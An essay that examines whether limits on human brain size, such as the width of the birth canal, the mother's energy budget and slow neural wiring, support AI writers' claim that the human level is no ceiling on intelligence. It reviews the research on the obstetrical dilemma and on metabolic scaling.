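# Birth-canal and metabolic limits on human brain size as arguments against an intelligence ceiling

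## The argument from the limits of the human body

Several writers on artificial intelligence argue that features of the human body limit human intelligence, such as the width of the birth canal, the energy a brain consumes and the slowness of neurons, and that machines need not share these limits. They are arguing against an intelligence ceiling, a level of problem-solving ability that no mind, or no mind of a given kind, could exceed. If people are already just below such a ceiling, AI might match the best human scientists and then stop improving.

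*The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building smarter-than-human AI, contains a short version of this argument. MIRI writes that the human birth canal "can only widen so much before hindering bipedal locomotion", and that this held back the evolution of larger brains. Giving an AI ten times the computing power, by contrast, is sometimes "just a matter of connecting ten times as many GPUs", the chips on which most AI runs. MIRI grants that this can take some work, but considers it easier than widening the human pelvis. It concludes that AI is therefore much less likely to stay stuck for long at about the level of the best human scientists.

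In *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, wrote that human ability is "not a natural plateau for intelligence" but a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker" that evolution left because neurons fire slowly and a primate's birth canal limits the size of the skull. He expected machines to pass this marker on their way to the highest intelligence that physics allows.

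In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that the number of neurons in an animal is "most obviously limited by cranial volume and metabolic constraints". He adds that cooling, development time and signal delays may also matter in larger brains, and that computer hardware can grow until it meets far higher physical limits. The passage is part of a list of ten advantages of digital minds, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. It does not mention the birth canal, which Bostrom discusses in work on human enhancement.

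### The biology behind the claim

A trait spreads when its carriers leave more surviving offspring than their rivals do, so its drawbacks matter as much as its benefits, and natural selection does not maximize every useful ability. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives the example of bats that hunt in uncluttered surroundings. These bats need a lot of food but little intelligence, and their brains are small for their bodies.

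Brains use a lot of energy, usually measured as a share of basal metabolic rate (BMR), the energy a body uses at complete rest. The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but accounts for 20–25% of BMR, according to an article in Inference. In newborns the share is around 60%, as Bostrom and colleagues note, and the mother has to supply that energy.

The obstetrical dilemma is the hypothesis that human birth is a compromise between upright walking, which keeps the pelvis small, and selection for large brains, which enlarges the newborn's head.

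Anthropologists have used this hypothesis to explain why human newborns are helpless when other primates are well developed at birth, a trait called secondary altriciality. A human baby is born with a brain under 30% of adult size, which nearly doubles in the first year, according to Scientific American's *Why Humans Give Birth to Helpless Babies*. On the traditional account, the baby is born early, while its head still fits through the birth canal. When the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and colleagues tested this account, the results did not match its predictions, but one of them acknowledged in Scientific American's *How to Apply an Evolutionary Hypothesis about Gestation to Your Pregnancy* that they had not proven the popular story wrong.

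### The argument in five steps

MIRI, Muehlhauser and Bostrom all state the idea in a few sentences and leave some of the reasoning unspoken. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. More brain tissue, or faster brain tissue, would give more intelligence.
2. More intelligence would have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so selection would have favoured it.
3. A cost specific to bodies stopped the increase. Perhaps the head became too large to deliver, or the brain too hungry to feed.
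4. Machines do not pay that cost.
5. So the human level is no ceiling for machines.

The premise that more brain tissue would give more intelligence needs qualifying. Bostrom supports it by comparing people with other apes. A human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's, and modest changes in brain volume and wiring seem to have had enormous consequences. But the same passage notes that the human brain is only a fifth the size of a sperm whale's, so the quantity of tissue clearly isn't enough. The premise has to mean that more tissue of the human kind, arranged about as well, would give more intelligence. That is plausible, but it is a claim about brains nobody has observed. Someone who believes in a ceiling has the most reason to challenge this premise, because if extra tissue adds little, people may already be near the point where returns run out, and machines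 could reach the same limit.

Doubt that selection favoured more intelligence gives much less support to the idea of a ceiling. Hunter-gatherers on the savannah may already have been as intelligent as was useful. If so, brains stopped growing because more intelligence brought no benefit, which is not evidence about what a larger brain could do.

The third premise depends on the word "specific". The Conversation's *Give up on developing a “super-brain”* reports the view of two British psychologists that people could not become brighter without giving up other evolutionary advantages. They point to higher rates of autism, synaesthesia (a blending of the senses) and other neural conditions among people of above-average cognitive function. Such a trade-off comes from how the brain works, so no change to the pelvis or the diet would remove it. Whether a machine would face a similar trade-off depends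 on the cause. A machine would avoid it if the cause is a quirk of how neurons grow, but might not if any system that gets better at one kind of thinking gets worse at another.

### A modest conclusion and a strong one

People draw two conclusions from these steps. The weaker one is that the human level of intelligence is no evidence of a ceiling. The stronger one is that machines can go far beyond the human level.

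The modest conclusion is that the present level of human intelligence gives no reason to believe or doubt that a ceiling lies just above it. If there were such a ceiling, human intelligence would stop at about its present level. It would also stop there if no ceiling were nearby but larger heads killed mothers in childbirth and larger brains needed more food than people could get. Both explanations fit the observation equally well.

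Showing that the body would have limited human intelligence even without a general ceiling removes one reason to believe in such a ceiling. But it gives no reason to think that intelligence could go far beyond ours or that a machine could reach that level.

So the strong conclusion needs separate support, which its defenders try to provide. Muehlhauser lists faster signals, long chains of sequential steps, more hardware, better reasoning methods and a program's ability to inspect and edit itself. In a 2009 answer for the website Edge, Bostrom suggested that better architectures and learning algorithms may matter even more than speed and memory. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's third chapter, says that nobody knows how intelligent a biological or synthetic mind could be, but that synthetic minds can be much more intelligent than biological ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky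 and Nate Soares of MIRI go further in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, writing that machines could get near the limits of physical possibility on every point where human brains fall short.

Most of these reasons come from engineering and don't depend on the birth canal. Evidence that the pelvis never limited brain size would neither strengthen nor weaken the case for fast, copyable, editable minds.

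### The evolutionary optimality challenge

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already worked out a more careful way to ask why people are not cleverer. They wanted a test for proposed human enhancements such as drugs or genetic changes. They took seriously the suspicion that tampering with a complicated evolved system usually makes it worse, and turned it into a question, the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved it?

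In "The Wisdom of Nature," Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg compare evolution to a surpassingly great engineer and ask how anyone could hope to improve on its work. The comparison doesn't assume a literal designer. It is useful because it fails in particular cases, where far less capable human engineers might still do better. The paper's 2021 revision, with Matthew van der Merwe as third author, sorts the possible answers to their question into three kinds.

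Evolution adapted people to a life of hunting and gathering. Conditions have since changed, so a tradeoff that suited that life may no longer be the right one.

*Evolutionary incapacity.* Evolution could not produce some traits, such as teeth with diamond enamel. It cannot reach others because the intermediate steps would lower fitness. The appendix may be an example. A smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so selection cannot shrink it away gradually, even if people would be better off without one. And sometimes evolution has not had enough time. Bostrom and colleagues cite a calculation that a recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% needs 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it, which is about 230,000 years at 25 years a generation.

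*Value discordance* arises because evolution selects for reproduction, while people care about other things. Contraception is the paper's clearest example. MIRI's remark that people are far from optimal at mental arithmetic, which evolution never shaped their brains to do, also fits this category.

Bostrom and Sandberg's "The Wisdom of Nature" treats larger brains as a case of altered tradeoffs, in which the drawbacks that kept a trait from evolving have since weakened. Food was scarce for most of human history, so a brain that needed more energy was dangerous, but for most people in rich countries the extra food is now a minor expense. The birth canal severely limited the size of a newborn's head, and modern obstetrics, especially caesarean section, has partly lifted that limit. The paper concludes that a treatment that moderately increased brain growth in the womb, or slightly prolonged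 it in infancy, would pass its test for enhancements, because we can see why evolution did not provide it and why that reason no longer applies. It is more cautious about stimulants that reduce sleep, because the functions of sleep are poorly understood and the harm of losing it is therefore unknown. An enhancement passes only if we can identify the specific drawback that no longer applies, rather than assume there must have been one.

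In that example, Bostrom and colleagues mention that brains could get around the birth-canal limit by growing less before birth and more afterwards, as human brains already do to a great extent. This complicates the popular version of the argument, because a narrow pelvis alone cannot cap adult brain size. With a larger brain, however, parents would have to care for their young through a longer and riskier childhood. Any bodily limit on adult brain size must therefore involve that burden, the food a larger brain needs, or something else besides the width of the pelvis.

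Both chapters are about enhancing humans, so applying the challenge to machines extends it. Part of this extension is easy, because much of the worry about enhancement is that it will damage a delicate system that already works, and someone building a machine from scratch has no such system to damage.

The absence of silicon chips in nature may explain why machines could surpass brains in raw speed, but it is a weaker explanation for why they could surpass them in general intelligence. According to the paper, evolution probably could not have made high-performance chips, but this matters only if it also could not have achieved the same effect by other means. That may be true of speed, since no neuron is nearly as fast as a transistor. But if ordinary brain tissue could have provided more intelligence, the absence of chips does not explain why brains stopped growing, and the argument still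 depends on the limits that the body places on brain size.

### Getting there first

Bostrom offers another explanation of the human level of intelligence, one that doesn't require a limit. In *Science AMA series*, a public question session on Reddit, Bostrom (2014) wrote that people are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". In his view, they fill that niche because they reached it first, not because they are especially well suited to it. He also sees no reason to think *Homo sapiens* has reached "the apex of cognitive effectiveness attainable in a biological system", according to a collection of his quotations on organism.earth.

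Suppose intelligence rose in small steps over millions of years, and that some level of it is enough to start farming, writing and eventually machinery. Because the steps are small, the first species to reach that level ends up only just above it. After that, culture changes far faster than genes. Farming is roughly 12,000 years old, or about 480 generations, and the mutation in the calculation above needed 9,200 generations to spread to half a population. In the terms of the evolutionary optimality challenge, this shortage of time is a lag, which is a form of incapacity, whereas the birth canal and the food supply are altered tradeoffs.

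If Bostrom is right that humans were just the first species intelligent enough to start a technological civilization, the argument does not need the premise that a bodily limit stopped the increase in brain size, because nothing had to stop it. The argument would still show that human intelligence is no guide to how much more intelligence is possible, since humans would have only just reached the threshold for civilization. But there could also be a ceiling a little above the human level.

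The two explanations predict different ways of improving human intelligence. If the body's limits stopped us, the easy improvements should be those where modern life has relaxed a limit, as it has with plentiful food and caesareans. If we are merely the first species that became smart enough to build a technological civilization, genetic changes should still offer plenty of room for improvement. *SRG 4*, a summary of part of Bostrom's second chapter, describes the kind of genetic improvement he has in mind, with technologies that might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

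The two explanations also imply different fossil records. If a bodily cost had stopped the growth of the brain, fossil skulls should show brain size rising and then levelling off well before farming began. If humans were simply the first species to become intelligent enough for civilization, there is no reason for a long plateau, and brains should still have been growing (or improving in some other way) when civilization began. The period since farming began is too short to distinguish the two. Human brain volume roughly tripled over the last 2.5 million years, by the figure in Inference. At a steady pace, that comes to about half a percent in 12,000 years, which would be lost among the ordinary differences between skulls. Over 300,000 years, roughly the age of our species, the same pace gives about 14%, which ought to be visible.

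Skull size is not conclusive evidence, because wiring can improve while volume stays the same, and a plateau in size could also mean that extra intelligence was no longer an advantage. Other evidence that Bostrom and colleagues cite in the 2021 chapter is just as hard to interpret. One estimate is that selection on brain weight was very weak during the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended shortly before farming. That might mean the disadvantages of a heavier brain had nearly come to equal its benefits, or only that brain weight was increasing slowly. They also cite variants of brain-development genes that arose and spread within the last 37,000 years. These suggest that intelligence may still have been evolving, though a gene can affect brain development without making anyone more intelligent.

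MIRI uses both explanations in a single paragraph, saying that evolution has tried few of the possible kinds of general intelligence because our species is young, and that the birth canal was a bottleneck. Both can be true if the bottleneck slowed the growth in brain size without ending it. But a long plateau would count against the idea that evolution had merely run out of time, while if brains grew steadily until farming began, that would count against the view that the pelvis had already stopped their growth.

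## Whether the pelvis or the mother's energy limits the newborn's brain

The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn named the obstetrical dilemma in a 1960 article on tools and human evolution. He thought evolution had resolved the conflict between walking and large brains by "delivery of the fetus at a much earlier stage of development". Xu, Kun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form* that Washburn never said what he meant by "earlier stage", and that some readers took him to mean a shorter pregnancy.

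People now use one name for two claims. One is that the pelvis is a compromise between birth and walking (or something else that favours a smaller canal). The other is that human pregnancy ends early. The ambiguity matters because the claim about early birth has held up much less well than the claim about the pelvis.

### The case for the pelvis

Grunstra, Betti and colleagues defend the compromise in *There is an obstetrical dilemma* (2023). A human baby usually has to turn during birth to match the changing shape of the canal, and the mother's pelvic joints give very little. People everywhere help each other through labour, which other primates hardly ever do. Without midwives or doctors, far more mothers and babies die, and obstructed labour is a major reason. Even in 2020, about 223 mothers died for every 100,000 live births, according to *Humans are not unique* (2026), though a baby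 too big for the canal is only one of the causes.

The best evidence for a pelvic limit comes from comparing the sexes. Women are smaller than men on average, yet their birth canals are larger in absolute terms in every population studied. Across primates and other placental mammals, this sex difference tends to be greater in species whose newborns are larger relative to their mothers. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion* (2026) describes the same difference in Neanderthals, with larger canals in females at the inlet, middle and outlet. This pattern is hard to explain unless childbirth has selected for larger birth canals in females.

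Grunstra and colleagues use a model to explain why selection did not widen the birth canal further. In the model, a canal that is slightly too wide does a little harm, which increases gradually with width, but one that is slightly too narrow can kill. The average width that gives a population the most surviving children is therefore close to the width at which birth becomes dangerous, and some women in every generation have canals that are too narrow. They acknowledge that this is a model, not a direct observation, but it explains how a deadly problem could persist for so long.

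However, a tight fit doesn't by itself show that upright walking is the cause. *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* (2026) compares newborn heads with pelvic inlets, the entrances to the birth canal, across the primate order. Some small primates have an even tighter fit than humans do, though they don't habitually walk upright.

### Pregnancy is not short

Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues tested both claims in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (2012), starting with the length of pregnancy. Earlier studies had compared it with adult brain size, which makes human pregnancy look short because the adult human brain is so large. Dunsworth and colleagues instead compared it with the mother's body mass, as a stand-in for the resources she can draw on.

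In a comparison of 21 primate species, human pregnancy was 37 days longer than expected for a primate of our body mass. Only orangutans had a longer pregnancy in relative terms. The human newborn's brain is also about one standard deviation larger than expected, and 47% larger than a newborn gorilla's. Human mothers therefore invest more in the fetus before birth than other apes do, the opposite of what would be expected if human pregnancy were cut short.

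Grunstra and colleagues accept this. In their view the "solution" of early birth was a mistake, but the conflict in the pelvis is real.

### Do wide hips make walking costly?

With each step, a walker stands on one leg, and the body's weight tends to tip the pelvis down on the unsupported side. The abductor muscles on the outside of the hip resist this tipping. The farther from the hip joint the body's load acts, the harder they must pull. Anatomists had assumed that this distance is half the distance between the two hip joints, so wider hips would always make walking take more energy.

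Dunsworth and colleagues report measurements of the real distance in 15 men and women as they moved. Hip width did not predict it (R² below 0.001, where 1 is perfect prediction). Small differences in how people walk and run seem to cancel any disadvantage of wider hips.

Warrener, Lewton and colleagues (2015), in *A Wider Pelvis Does Not Increase Locomotor Cost in Humans*, then measured the energy people used on a treadmill from their oxygen consumption. Women used 2.19 joules per kilogram per metre when walking and men 2.14, which is no real difference, and when running they used 3.49 and 3.48. One result did fit the traditional view, an estimate that women's hip abductors used about a third more energy than men's. But these muscles account for only some 7% of the energy used in walking, and Warrener and colleagues traced the difference to the muscles' shorter lever arms in women. The women's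 hip joints were only 4 mm further apart than the men's, although parts of their birth canals were about 1.5 cm wider. Apparently the canal can be a good deal wider without the hip joints being much further apart.

Grunstra and colleagues are not persuaded by Warrener's study, whose subjects were fit young recreational runners. Our ancestors have walked upright for at least four million years, so selection will already have removed pelvises very poorly suited to walking, and only a weak relationship between hip width and energy use should remain. A reanalysis of Warrener's data found that energy use rises slightly with hip width among women. Grunstra and colleagues found the same when they reanalysed a muscle model of 23 women, even after adjusting for weight, height and speed.

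Researchers can test pelvises that no longer exist, or never did, only by simulating them. In *Testing the limits*, Gildee and Kramer (2026) used recordings of ten adults walking and moved the hip joints in each person's computer model 20% and 40% further apart. The abductors worked harder, as the traditional account predicts, but other muscles worked less, and total muscle power stayed within the normal variation between people. This is good evidence that wide hips would not cripple a walker, but weaker evidence that they would have no disadvantage, because selection can act on differences much smaller than that variation. Gildee and Kramer cite another simulation in which hips 20% wider raised the energy the whole body uses by about 1%. A treadmill study of forty people would be unlikely to detect such a small difference, but it might still matter over thousands of generations.

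In a far larger sample, Xu and colleagues used a deep-learning model to measure the pelvis in body scans of 31,115 people from the UK Biobank, a medical database. They found 180 places in the genome linked to pelvic proportions. People with larger birth canals reported walking more slowly and had more hip arthritis, but they also had less back pain, so the overall effect on movement was mixed. The scans did not include measurements of energy use.

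The clearer disadvantage of a wide birth canal was its effect on the pelvic floor, the sheet of muscle and ligament that closes the bottom of the pelvis. In an upright animal, the pelvic floor has to hold up the organs and, in pregnancy, the fetus. Women with wider canals were more likely to have a prolapse, in which organs sag out of place (odds ratio 1.21, where 1 would mean no link), and women with genes for wider canals had slightly more prolapse and incontinence. Genes for narrow canals were associated with obstructed labour and emergency caesareans. This trade-off between birth and the pelvic floor would exist even if wide hips made no difference to walking.

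Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023), in *Take it to the limit*, argue instead that most of these tests measure the wrong thing, because Washburn stressed the shortening of the hipbone, not the width of the pelvis. Upright walking favours a short distance between the hip joint and the joint where the pelvis meets the spine, and bringing those joints closer together narrows the birth canal from front to back. If so, evidence that a pelvis wider from side to side adds little to the energy used in walking doesn't count against Washburn's original idea.

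### How much wider would it have to be?

Suppose the fetus stayed in the womb until its brain had reached 40% of adult size, as a newborn chimpanzee's has. Dunsworth and colleagues put that at 640 cubic centimetres (cc), compared with 350–400 cc for a real newborn. They treat the head as a sphere, so its volume is V = πd³/6 and its diameter is d = ∛(6V/π). The diameter is 10.7 cm for 640 cc and 8.9 cm for 375 cc, so a brain 70% larger needs a sphere only 20% wider.

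Adding the membranes, bone and skin, they estimate a head 11–12 cm across. A typical newborn's is about 9 cm, so the pelvic inlet would need to be about 3 cm wider. If anything, this is too much, because their 9 cm figure leaves almost no room for bone and skin around a 375 cc brain. Measured the same way, the two brains differ by less than 2 cm across. The larger brain's 640 cc is also 40% of a 1,600 cc adult brain, which is on the large side.

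Dunsworth and colleagues add that an extra 3 cm is within the range of living women's pelvises, but the average would have to increase by that much. Wells, Bezerra and colleagues (2026), in *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis*, scanned 68 young women of South Asian ancestry in the UK. Their pelvic inlets averaged 12.9 cm from front to back, with a standard deviation of 0.9 cm. Hardly any woman in such a group would have an inlet 3 cm longer than average, since that is more than three standard deviations. The average could shift that far over evolutionary time, but it is a bigger change than "3 cm" suggests. The calculation also leaves out the shoulders, which can get stuck too.

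### A ceiling on the mother's energy

If the pelvis could have widened, something else must stop the fetus from growing. Dunsworth and colleagues propose in their "energetics of gestation and growth" (EGG) hypothesis that birth comes when the fetus needs more energy than the mother's metabolism can supply.

The relevant measure is metabolic scope, total daily energy use divided by basal metabolic rate (BMR). For a pregnant woman, researchers add the energy she stores in new tissue to her daily energy use, then divide by her BMR from before the pregnancy. Tour de France cyclists can approach a scope of 4 or 5, but people generally do not sustain more than about 2.5.

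The pregnancy figures behind the hypothesis come from 12 British women. Before pregnancy, their basal metabolic rate (BMR) averaged 1,446 kcal a day. At 36 weeks they were using 2,689 kcal a day and storing another 214 in fat and protein, for a total of 2,903 kcal, or 2.01 times their pre-pregnancy BMR. Six weeks earlier the ratio was already 2.00. The mothers seemed to have reached a plateau, while on this account the energy needs of a fetus rise faster and faster. Dunsworth and colleagues calculate that another month of pregnancy would probably take the mother past 2.1 times BMR, more than she could sustain. After birth the baby grows more slowly, and the mother can meet its needs.

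If the pelvis has simply adapted to the size of the newborn's head, they still have to explain why the fit is so tight. They offer four possible explanations and don't choose between them. Selection may limit women's overall body size, and with it the size of the pelvis. A wider pelvis may harm speed, stability or the pelvic floor. Richer diets may have made babies larger too recently for the pelvis to have adapted. Or birth may happen when it does because that timing suits the developing brain. The second explanation is close to the obstetrical dilemma itself, as they acknowledge, with the pelvis as a further limit behind the metabolic one.

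Cordey and colleagues reexamined the energy figures using 12 studies that covered 303 women in richer and poorer countries, and calculated metabolic scope in the same way. In four of the studies, average metabolic scope passed 2.1 by week 36. Across all the studies, mean energy use kept rising until birth. Energy use also varied widely between groups of women while the length of pregnancy hardly varied, which is odd if energy use determines when birth happens.

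Some of these data are weak. The highest early figure, 2.33, comes from six Gambian women whom the researchers compared with a different group of women who were not pregnant. Two other studies had no measurements from before pregnancy, so Cordey and colleagues filled in averages. But one of the four studies that found values above the proposed limit followed 63 American women, who reached 2.19. Since so many women exceed the limit weeks before giving birth, it can't be as low as Dunsworth and colleagues proposed.

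The ceiling could be higher than 2.1. Cordey and colleagues mention an extrapolation from endurance athletes that puts it at 2.5, but a fetus would find that even harder to reach. They calculate that a fetus at 40 weeks would have to weigh about 4.9 kg to cross 2.1 and 6.9 kg to cross 2.5, while the babies in these studies averaged 3.35 kg.

The 4.9 kg figure probably overstates the case against the hypothesis. A fetus of that weight would need about 750 kcal a day, roughly the whole gap between the ceiling and what the British women used before pregnancy. But the mother's own body also needs more energy in pregnancy. At week 36 those women needed 628 kcal a day more than before, of which a typical fetus would account for about 383. If the mother's own share stayed the same, a fetus would reach the ceiling at about 4.1 kg. That is still well above the average birth weight, so the objection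 holds, though it is weaker.

Breastfeeding is another problem for the idea that the mother's energy is the limit, because it takes more energy than pregnancy. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues, 2025) notes that mothers reach their maximum sustained metabolic scope, the highest multiple of their resting energy use that they can keep up, while breastfeeding rather than before birth. A woman who can supply more energy after birth was probably not at her limit before it, unless the placenta restricts how much reaches the fetus. Cordey and colleagues also doubt that it does, since mothers can carry twins and, in exceptional cases, a single fetus of up to 10 kg.

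None of this supports the idea that the pelvis sets the date of birth. Xu and colleagues found no link between the proportions of the pelvis and the length of pregnancy, although if the pelvis set the date, one might expect women with narrower birth canals to give birth earlier. They also found that genes for a wider head tend to go with genes for a wider pelvic inlet (a genetic correlation of 0.22, where 1 is a complete match). This suggests that the head and pelvis evolved together, which Dunsworth and Grunstra would both expect.

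*Humans as inverted bats* (2019) argues that both hypotheses could be true, because the metabolic hypothesis concerns how the timing of birth is set and the obstetrical dilemma concerns what selection favoured. The study by Wells and colleagues suggests that the two limits may be connected. Women with larger organs and higher resting energy use, who can probably nourish a larger fetus, also tended to have larger pelvises, partly because they had grown taller. If growth does link the limits, it will be hard to tell from living women which one a fetus would reach first.

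### From the newborn's brain to the adult's

MIRI states as fact that the birth canal can only widen so far before it hinders walking, but specialists dispute this. It is also the least supported part of the obstetrical dilemma, since there is better evidence that a wider canal harms the pelvic floor. The error matters little to the argument about machines, because these limits all come from the body, and a computer has no pelvis, pelvic floor or placenta.

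A larger gap in the argument is that both hypotheses are about the brain at birth, and, as Bostrom and colleagues noted, more growth after birth can get around a limit on its size at that point. Cordey and colleagues put the newborn's brain at 28% of the size of the mother's, so a newborn with a 375 cc brain would have one of about 1,340 cc as an adult. If the share at birth fell to 23%, the same newborn could reach 1,600 cc with no change to the pelvis or to pregnancy. The share can be much lower in other mammals, ranging from about 30% down to under 5% in rodents and carnivores, according to Burkart and colleagues.

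In most primates, newborn and adult brain size apparently evolved together, and species with larger adult brains have newborn brains that are larger in about the same proportion. If evolution couldn't change the two sizes separately, a limit at birth would also limit the adult brain. But *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* (Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues, 2023), which compared 140 species of placental mammals, found that humans had broken away from this pattern. Of all the lineages in the sample, ours evolved fastest towards being born with a small share of adult brain size. This happened because the adult brain was larger than expected, not because the newborn brain was small or pregnancy was short.

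This changes what we can infer from the helplessness of human babies. The zoologist Adolf Portmann thought that a human would need 18 to 21 months in the womb to be born as mature as a chimpanzee. Gómez-Robles and colleagues used a timetable of brain development that holds across mammals and estimated 10.7 months. Only 13 of the 215 events in that timetable moved from before birth to after it during human evolution, and most of those 13 were the start of myelination, the insulation of nerve fibres, in various parts of the brain. Human babies are a little less developed than other newborn apes because a large brain takes longer to build, and much of that building happens after birth, when the pelvis no longer limits the brain's size.

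The burden of a longer childhood remains one possible reason why adult brains stopped evolving to be larger. Burkart and colleagues argue that a mother who raises slow-maturing children alone has fewer of them, so a species can evolve larger brains only if others help to feed and carry the young.

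## What limits the size and speed of the adult brain

After birth, a child's brain can grow too large to fit through the mother's pelvis, but it still needs a lot of energy. It uses most of a newborn's resting energy and about a fifth of an adult's. A larger brain also needs longer wiring. In *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011), the journalist Douglas Fox asks whether physics keeps brains from becoming much more powerful.

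### Paying for the energy

The energy a brain needs depends more on its number of neurons than on its volume. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) estimates that a neuron uses roughly the same energy in different species, about six billionths of a kilocalorie a day. The 86 billion neurons in a human brain would then need about 520 kcal a day, and a gorilla's 33 billion about 200. The human figure is probably too high, since *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) gives the brain's power as 15 watts, or 310 kcal a day. The estimated difference between humans and gorillas, some 300 kcal, is only about three bananas' worth of energy, but great apes already forage for up to eight hours a day, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a later version of Fox's article.

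The expensive-tissue hypothesis, which Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995, holds that humans freed up energy for a larger brain by shrinking the gut, another organ that uses a lot of energy, once they ate food that was easier to digest. Among 18 species of monkeys and apes, those with larger brains tended to have smaller guts. But Isler and van Schaik (2014), in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, report that their group found no such trade-off in a larger sample of 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates, and studies of bats and birds found none either. Guppies bred for large brains did have smaller guts, and they also had fewer young. Isler and van Schaik think the hypothesis might still hold for the case it was meant to explain, humans compared with great apes, but nobody has good enough data on the bodies of apes to check.

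Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, argue that a large primate can support a big body or a lot of neurons, but not both, because it can eat for only so many hours a day and raw food yields little energy per hour. On their account, our ancestors probably escaped this trade-off by cooking, which gets more energy out of the same food.

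Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, dispute this. They write a primate's daily energy needs, in kcal, as

E = 103 × M^0.75 + 6 × 10⁻⁹ × N

where M is the mass of the body without the brain, in kilograms, and N is the number of neurons. For a 70 kg person with 86 billion neurons this comes to nearly 3,000 kcal, and the brain accounts for about a sixth of it. Someone who gathers 250 kcal an hour would need twelve hours to find that much food, but at 500 kcal an hour six would do. So what matters most is how much food people can get in an hour, and cooking is only one way to raise that. Better tools or more meat might do as well.

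Their other evidence is less convincing. Mice got no more energy from cooked beef than from raw beef, but cooking may help more with plants. The earliest strong evidence of controlled fire that Cornélio and colleagues accept is 790,000 years old, from Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel. By then, human ancestors had long had brains of over 800 cc, nearly twice the size of an early australopithecine's. But old campfires leave few traces, so cooking could have begun much earlier. Herculano-Houzel puts the start of cooking at around 1.5 million years ago.

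Humans may power their larger brains by burning more energy overall. Isler and van Schaik report that differences in basal metabolic rate account for up to 35% of the variation in relative brain size among primates. They also compare people with chimpanzees of about the same fat-free body mass. At rest, the chimpanzees use 1,080–1,250 kcal a day and the people use 1,230–1,500, so the difference could supply much of the energy a larger brain needs. But the chimpanzee figures come from 27 animals, most of them infants.

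The remaining explanation is that mothers had help feeding and carrying their young. Past some brain size, which Isler and van Schaik call the "gray ceiling", a population without such help breeds too slowly to recover from bad years. Burkart and colleagues put this ceiling at about 665 cc, roughly half the size of a modern woman's brain, for apes that raise their young alone. They argue that a better diet alone could not have lifted this limit, because it does not make children grow up faster.

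These accounts have different implications for a world with plenty of food. If brains grew by taking energy from the gut, well-fed people could support more of both. If feeding time was the obstacle, rich food that takes minutes to eat has removed it. If total energy use was the limit, people could now sustain a larger brain too, provided the food supply is steady, since hunger can damage a brain permanently and primates with very seasonal diets tend to have smaller brains. But if mothers needed help raising children, more food is not enough, because a child who matures even more slowly would need more years of care. None of this means that brains will grow, because selection would favor larger brains only if they also brought a benefit.

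### Why faster wiring takes up so much room

Communication uses about 80% of the energy in the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and this demand keeps neurons from firing most of the time. A neuron can fire about 100 times a second, but Hofman cites an estimate that axons in the cortex, the fibers that carry neurons' signals, can sustain an average of only about seven signals a second.

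Signals also travel slowly along axons. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick (1995), in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, put the speed at about 1 metre per second in bare axons and 10 in thin axons insulated with myelin, a fatty coating. A signal therefore takes about 100 milliseconds (ms) to travel 10 cm along a bare axon and 10 ms along a thin insulated one. The fastest axons carry signals across the whole cortex in 1–5 ms, but they are thick, so the skull has room for only a limited number of them.

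Conduction speed in an unmyelinated axon is proportional to the square root of its diameter (v ∝ √d), so doubling the speed requires four times the diameter. The cross-section (πd²/4) then becomes sixteen times as large, and an axon of the same length takes up sixteen times the volume. If a brain consisted only of axons and all of them were enlarged this way, it would become ∛16, or about 2.5, times as wide. Signals would travel twice as fast but take about a quarter longer to cross it. This estimate leaves out the extra length the axons would need, which would make the brain wider still.

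Thick axons also use more energy. Fox reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster, which fits the square-root rule (√2 ≈ 1.41).

Myelin partly eases this limit. It makes signals about ten times as fast in an axon of the same width, though an axon can gain this only once. In myelinated axons, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter, so doubling the speed takes four times the cross-section instead of sixteen. By the same calculation, the brain would be four times the size and 1.6 times as wide, and the time signals take to cross it would fall by only about a fifth.

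False signals limit how thin axons can be. A neuron fires when ion channels, tiny valves in its membrane, open, and heat alone can open one by accident. A thick axon has so many channels that one accidental opening makes no difference. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that an axon about 150–200 nanometres wide has so few channels that a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100.

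### Is the brain near a limit of its own?

Cochrane and colleagues conclude from trade-offs like these that the human brain is "at, or near, the capability limits" of a system made of neurons. They find that blood could cool a brain at least ten times as wide, so heat is not the obstacle, although blood vessels would take up a larger share of the space in a larger brain.

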